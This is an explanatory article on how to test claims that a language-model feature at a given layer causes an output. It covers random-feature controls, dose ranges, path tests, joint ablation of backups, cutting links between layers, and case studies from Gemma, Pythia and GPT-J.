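Researchers usually test the strongest paths in a graph, so they could see effects in the expected direction most of the time even where predictions match poorly overall. Grouping features into supernodes probably helps too, because some of the errors in individual features cancel. This explanation works well for the direction of effects but not for their size. The case studies rarely tested whether effects had the predicted size, so they could succeed even if the errors in size were large.

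Larger edits made the predictions worse in the normalization example, so the large steering factors in many case studies don't explain the successes. Larger edits may change the output more clearly, but they should also make the size of the change harder to predict.

The choice of layers also affects what a successful prediction shows. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through later features from layer 13 onward. If constrained patching covers layers 1 to 12, only the five MLPs in layers 13 to 17 can respond to the edit, whereas an edit at layer 1 alone would have to pass through 16 later MLPs. Success when patching layers 1 to 12 is therefore evidence only about the last part of the path.

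Prompt selection probably contributed too. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention patterns weren't central to the computation, and that graphs were essentially useless for many other prompts. The published successes therefore don't show how often predictions hold on an arbitrary prompt.

The decay also appeared when the researchers perturbed upstream features, which they consider the most realistic test, so it can't be dismissed as a product of artificial edits.

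Lin gives an example in which the graph predicted only part of the model's output. The prompt called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which is Austin. When he suppressed the features for "capital", the model answered "Texas", as the graph suggests. When he suppressed the features for "Texas", it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. The graph explains why the answer was still a state capital, but not why the state was New York. Lin calls the results strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

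## Tests for the claim that a feature at one layer causes an output

A researcher who writes that a feature at one layer causes an output may mean any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Tests it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Editing the feature changes the output as predicted | Matched random features, edits of several sizes, unrelated outputs, held-out prompts |
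| Path | The effect passes through particular later components | Direct against total effect, freezing or restoring those components, a sweep of the layer range |
| Necessity | The model depends on the feature for this output | Removal at ordinary values, joint removal with suspected backups |
| Location | The model performs the step at the feature's layer | Cutting links between layers, repetition with another type of transcoder |

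Removing an early feature may ruin the output because later layers depend on its signal, which shows that the feature is necessary but not that its layer performs the function. An edit may also leave the output intact even though the edited layer normally performs the function, because a backup takes over.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, similarly distinguish steering a behaviour from showing that the model uses a feature to produce it. They edited sparse autoencoder features and "dense" directions. A dense direction is the difference between the average activations on two classes of prompts. Although neither is a transcoder feature, editing them also adds multiples of known vectors to the residual stream.

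### Showing that the feature affects the output

An active feature may play no part in the output. According to a post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, two features can fire on the same prompt yet connect to entirely different later features, so only one influences the answer. Researchers therefore have to edit the feature and then rule out less interesting explanations for any change in the output.

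A large enough edit can change an output whichever feature is edited. Multiplying a feature's activation $a$ by a steering factor $M$ adds a vector of length $|M-1|\,a\,\|d\|$ to the residual stream, where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector, and a long enough vector disturbs almost any output. As a control, researchers can pick random features from the same layer and token position, with similar $a$ and $\|d\|$, and edit each by the same factor. If the tested feature is no different from 19 such features, it has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest effect. If several of the random features change the output as much as the tested one, the effect isn't specific to the tested feature.

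Published controls are often less strictly matched. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), for example, compares labelled features with the same number of randomly sampled ones, which doesn't by itself make the edits equal in size. Even in a well-matched control, random features may write in directions that later layers hardly read. A larger effect from the tested feature therefore shows that the model is sensitive to that feature's direction, but not that it normally relies on it.

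#### Edits within and beyond the natural range

Varying the size of an edit helps test whether a feature drives the output in normal use. Researchers record the range of the feature's activations on ordinary text, then set the feature to several values within that range before trying values outside it. An effect that appears only outside the range is evidence against the feature driving the output in normal use. How the effect changes with the size of the edit can also help distinguish a counterweight from a backup, as on the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues.

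Che and Li ran such a test on a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on names the model doesn't know. Earlier researchers had steered this feature to make the model decline to answer. Che and Li repeated that edit on 400 questions, which raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But the edit covered every token from the name to the end of the prompt and added a vector with about twice the norm of the residual stream.

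Che and Li then edited only the name's last token. Setting the feature near the 95th percentile of its ordinary activations raised the share by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value reached in the published steering raised it by 12 points. Their method can detect effects within the natural range, since setting a refusal direction to its average value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points.

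Even at an ordinary value, though, the edited stream may be in a state that no text produces.

#### Unrelated outputs and held-out prompts

An edit that changes the intended answer may change many others too. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, measure this with a neighbourhood score. For a similar prompt whose answer should stay the same, let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities of the edit's target answer before and after the edit:

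$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|p' - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

The denominator is the largest possible change in the probability, so the score is 1 when the probability doesn't change and 0 when it changes as much as it can. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is $1 - 0.3/0.9$, or about 0.67.

Researchers can test whether a feature edit is specific by applying it to unrelated prompts and checking whether the outputs stay the same. The feature is off on most of these prompts, so multiplying its activation would have no effect, and researchers have to add the same vector they added on the original prompt. Changes in many unrelated outputs suggest that the edit disrupts the model generally, but a lack of changes is evidence only about the outputs they checked.

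*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes two steering cases that show why such claims need testing. In one, removing 11 features and amplifying 63 others replaced the name "J.D." with "Suzanne" at a probability of about 0.95, and the model then named the right book, *The Hunger Games*. In the other, an attempt to change Minnesota to Florida caused very high collateral disruption but did not change the answer at the first position.

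Researchers use held-out prompts to test whether the features, factors and layers they chose also work on prompts that played no part in the choice. The held-out prompts should differ from the original ones in more than a few names. Che and Li built new noun sets for a test of subject-verb agreement because the existing test data reused the vocabulary from which other researchers had picked the features.

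New sentence templates make the test even harder. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares two templates for the same task in a Pythia model. The model uses the same attention head to detect a repeated name in both, but with one template that head also responds to the repeated word "to" and passes that signal through another head. If an edit fails on a new template, the claim is limited to the original wording but not disproved there, since the model may use a different circuit for each template.

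### Showing that the effect follows a particular path

If a feature affects a logit directly, its total effect should be close to its direct effect. Computing the direct effect takes one dot product, and measuring the total effect takes one run of the model with the feature edited. A large gap between the two effects is evidence against a direct path.

Ranking features by their direct effect on an output can misidentify the ones that cause it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether a model detects that researchers have steered it towards a concept. Removing the 200 transcoder features that most strongly promote the answer "Yes" directly had no measurable effect on detection. Other features, called gates, directly lower the logit for "Yes", yet removing fewer than 200 of them cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

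An edit's direct and total effects can be similar even when later layers are involved, because one later layer may amplify the change while another offsets it. To test a path through a component, researchers can repeat the edit while holding that component at its original output. Suppose the logit drops by 2 when all later components can respond, but by 0.6 when one later feature is held fixed. About 70% of the effect then depends on that feature's response. If the drop stays near 2, the proposed path is probably wrong. The shares for different components needn't add up to 100%, because components can interact.

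Che and Li use a test they call downstream rescue. They edit something early in the model, restore later features to their original values, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. On the agreement task in Pythia-70M, a very small model, restoring 147 features reversed 88% of the damage from an earlier edit.

That figure depended on how they restored the features. Adding decoder vectors reversed 88%. Adjusting the residual stream until the encoder produced almost exactly the target activations reversed only 56%. Later layers read the stream, not the encoder's output, so an edit can match the target activations more closely and still reverse less.

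#### A sweep with the range fixed in advance

Moving the end of a constrained patch one layer at a time, as in the acronym example, also tests whether an effect follows a proposed path. If the path runs through features at layer 13, the effect should shrink once the patched range includes that layer. If the effect shrinks much earlier, or stays at full size even when the range reaches the last layer, that is evidence against the path.

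Researchers should choose the layer range for the main result before measuring, and report the effect at every end layer alongside it. Choosing the range with the largest effect afterward inflates the result. Suppose a feature has no effect and researchers try 18 end layers, each giving an independent measurement with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 18 measurements would average about 0.18. Real ranges overlap, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but the estimate would still be biased upward.

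Constrained patching has its usual limits, such as decoder errors and frozen attention. The curve can also be misleadingly flat when a longer range freezes both a layer that passes the signal on and one that opposes it, because the two changes may cancel.

### Showing that the model needs the feature

Setting a feature to zero is a natural starting point, but zero may not be the value it takes on a comparable prompt without the behaviour. Che and Li instead pair a prompt $c_1$ that shows the behaviour with a similar prompt $c_0$ that doesn't. The feature's ordinary values on them are $Z_1$ and $Z_0$. Write $Y(c, z)$ for the average behaviour on prompt $c$ with the feature set to $z$, and $\Delta$ for the difference in behaviour between the unedited prompts. They then measure

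$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)}{\Delta}$$

Installation measures how much of the behaviour the feature's value can produce by itself. Removal measures how much of the behaviour disappears without that value, so it tests necessity more directly. The table gives the main results as fractions of the natural difference.

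| What Che and Li edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Direction for unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Direction for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Single feature for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |

Installing the Llama direction is almost enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it changes little. Probably either something else carries the same information or later layers compensate for the removal. Che and Li mention compensation as a possible reason but did not test for it. In Gemma the pattern is reversed, which suggests that the behaviour needs both the direction and something else that installing it doesn't supply. For the single Gemma feature, the intervals for the effects of installing and removing it both include zero.

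A low removal score suggests that a feature is not strictly necessary for a behaviour, but a feature the model uses can also score low if it is redundant. If two components are copies of each other, removing one leaves the behaviour intact, but restoring one after both are lost can bring the behaviour back. Che and Li therefore measure how much the model uses a feature by the larger of its removal and rescue scores.

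#### Removing suspected backups together

Joint removal tests redundancy more directly. Researchers remove the feature, then the suspected backup, then both. If $D$ is the resulting drop in the logit, the interaction between feature $A$ and backup $B$ is

$$I_{AB} = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$$

Suppose removing the feature causes a drop of 0.5, removing the backup a drop of 0.2, and removing both a drop of 3. The interaction is 2.3, so each largely compensates for the loss of the other. The output depends on at least one of them being present, but not on this feature in particular. If removing both also causes only a small drop, the pair isn't necessary either, at least while the rest of the model stays intact.

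Choosing which features to test together is hard. Ten candidates have 1,023 possible combinations, and larger groups have too many to test routinely. Gong and colleagues' Conditional Co-Ablation can narrow the search, but only if the candidates include features missing from the attribution graph. Large joint edits also need control groups matched in size and depth.

### Showing that the function sits at the layer

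An edit at layer 5 changes what every later layer reads, so it says little about which layer does the work. Cutting a single link is more precise. To cut the link from a feature at layer $\ell$ to the MLP at layer $m$, researchers remove the feature's contribution $a\,d$ only from what that MLP reads:

$$\text{MLP}^{(m)}(x) \;\to\; \text{MLP}^{(m)}(x - a\,d)$$

The rest of the model still receives the unchanged residual stream. Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of cut to determine whether several layers reinforce one feature or a later layer turns it into something new.

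Suppose a layer 5 feature writes 1 along a "Copenhagen" direction. If layer 9 adds another 0.5 along the same direction, cutting the link between the layers leaves 1 of the total 1.5. If layer 9 instead reads "Copenhagen" and writes "Denmark", the cut removes the "Denmark" signal entirely. In that case, a transcoder that represents both layers with one early feature would have skipped a real step. Lange and colleagues also suggest comparing the directions the two layers write along. If these are nearly perpendicular, the later layer isn't only amplifying the earlier one.

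If the model still produces the output after a feature's contribution is subtracted from a later MLP's input, that counts against the claim that the MLP needs this contribution. But the MLP may receive the same information from another feature, or through an attention head that read the feature earlier. The subtraction may also give the MLP an input it never receives on ordinary text. Replacing the contribution with its value on a similar prompt reduces that risk.

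#### Repetition with another transcoder

A feature's layer may depend on the type of transcoder, so a claim about location should hold when researchers repeat the analysis with another type. They trace the same prompts, look for a feature with a similar label and similar effects, and make an equivalent edit. If the second transcoder has no matching feature, or has one many layers away, the location is in doubt.

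Two transcoders trained on similar data may agree only because they share a bias towards memorizing repeated text, so their agreement isn't conclusive. If they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong.

Raw MLP neurons offer a third comparison. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) runs the same analysis on transcoder features and on neurons in Gemma-2-2B, using 100 prompts about capitals. Its neuron graphs keep the 150 strongest neurons, each with separate descriptions for positive and negative activation. A neuron belongs to a known layer, and no sparsity penalty can move its computation elsewhere. However, single neurons are harder to label, and pruning can drop a computation spread over many weak neurons.

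### The present-tense-verb feature at layer 22

The disputed MIT license circuits are a good case for these tests. Lange and colleagues argue that the present-tense features at layers 22 and 25, which help Gemma-2-2B predict "sell", represent a general grammatical step that the cross-layer transcoder misses.

In the first test, the features fired on 11 of 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. If firing were unrelated to such lists, the chance that all 11 firings would be on the prompts with lists is about 1 in 14,000. This is strong evidence of an association, although 20 controls are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 14%.

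If the model still predicted a present-tense verb on the other nine prompts, it did so without the features at the expected position, which would be evidence that they aren't necessary in general. Checking this requires only the model's predictions on the existing prompts.

In the steering experiment, a factor of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling", which supports the claim that the feature affects the output. The made-up license serves as one held-out prompt, and a change of verb form is more specific than what general disruption would usually produce.

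However, the result doesn't isolate layer 22, because the edit included the feature at layer 25. The factor is also outside the natural range. If the features are off on a comparable prompt, the factor corresponds to a dose of −2.4, well past full inversion.

#### What remains to be run

The next test of the effect is to edit the layer 22 feature alone with factors between 0 and 1, and to repeat the edit on matched random features from that layer. The 11 prompts on which the features fired could serve as a larger held-out set. Researchers could check unrelated outputs by adding the same vector on prompts where the next word isn't a verb. If "selling" is the top prediction only at negative factors, the output would still be sensitive to the direction, but there would be little evidence that the model ordinarily uses it.

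To test whether the layer 22 feature is necessary, researchers could pair the license text "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with a version that reads "publishing, distributing, sublicensing, and/or". They would measure the logit of "sell" minus the logit of "selling" for each version. They would then copy the feature's value from each version into the other and compare the resulting changes with the original difference between the versions. They could also remove the feature together with other features that promote present-tense verbs. If this had only a small effect, it would suggest that the model gets the verb form from somewhere else, such as a memorized copy of the license.

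Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0 to 25, so only three layers can change after an edit to the output of MLP 22. This makes the path comparatively easy to examine. Researchers could compare the direct and total effects, then repeat the edit with the layer 25 feature held at its original value. If the effect hardly changes, the earlier feature doesn't act through the later one. If the per-layer graph is right, removing the other group of features, which promote forms of "sell", should leave a different present-tense verb as the answer.

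The hardest claim to establish is which layer works out the verb form. The graph has direct edges from the embeddings of the listed verbs to the present-tense feature, which suggests that layer 22 works out the form from the words themselves. To test this, researchers could change only the input to MLP 22, replacing the outputs of earlier MLPs at that position with their values from the "publishing" version. If MLP 22 still writes the present-tense signal, it doesn't depend on those MLPs for the verb form. If the signal disappears, earlier layers had already supplied the verb form.

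A test should measure what the real MLP writes along the feature's decoder direction, because the transcoder feature's own weights already determine how it responds to the cut. Attention could still carry a result that an MLP computed at one of the earlier verbs, so a complete test would also have to cut the attention links from those verbs.

The only replication attempt so far counted against the claim, since Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder. A neuron graph for the license could help decide between the two accounts. If neurons at layer 22 write the verb-form signal on many different lists of verbs, the cross-layer transcoder has probably left out a real contribution. The link cuts would still be needed to determine whether that contribution is a new step or repeats an earlier one.

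### Finding a fact and changing it

Many researchers support a claim about where a behaviour arises in a model by editing that location and checking that the behaviour changes. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

The study used causal tracing to locate each fact. It added noise to the embeddings of the subject, for example "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". It then restored the original MLP outputs at one token over a window of five layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Separately, it used ROME to rewrite the weights of a single MLP so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

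If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with strong tracing effects. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success across facts and layers. Adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

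Part of the result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. Tracing predicted success best when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by having the edit restore the true answer on a noised prompt. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

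Weight edits are permanent, while feature edits change activations in a single run, so the finding about weight edits doesn't automatically apply to feature edits. But the same reasoning applies to both. If an edit can produce the same answer at almost any layer, success at one layer can't show that the model normally computes the answer there.

Che and Li found a similar gap for activation edits in 2026 and connect it to this earlier result. Their explanation is that a large edit can engage later computations that ordinary changes in the feature never reach. One of their experiments also shows that a researcher can pick the right place but the wrong feature. Gemma's accuracy is 11.2 percentage points higher when questions use an entity's common name instead of a rare one. Copying the whole residual stream at the name's last token from one prompt to the other recovered 10.6 points. Copying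 only the value of the known-name feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points, even though this feature fires more strongly on common names.

A single-layer edit can have little or no effect even when the model uses the feature. When Che and Li set the refusal direction to zero at one layer and one token, refusals fell by 5 percentage points. Removing the same direction at every layer and token lowered refusals by 45 points on the same 100 prompts.
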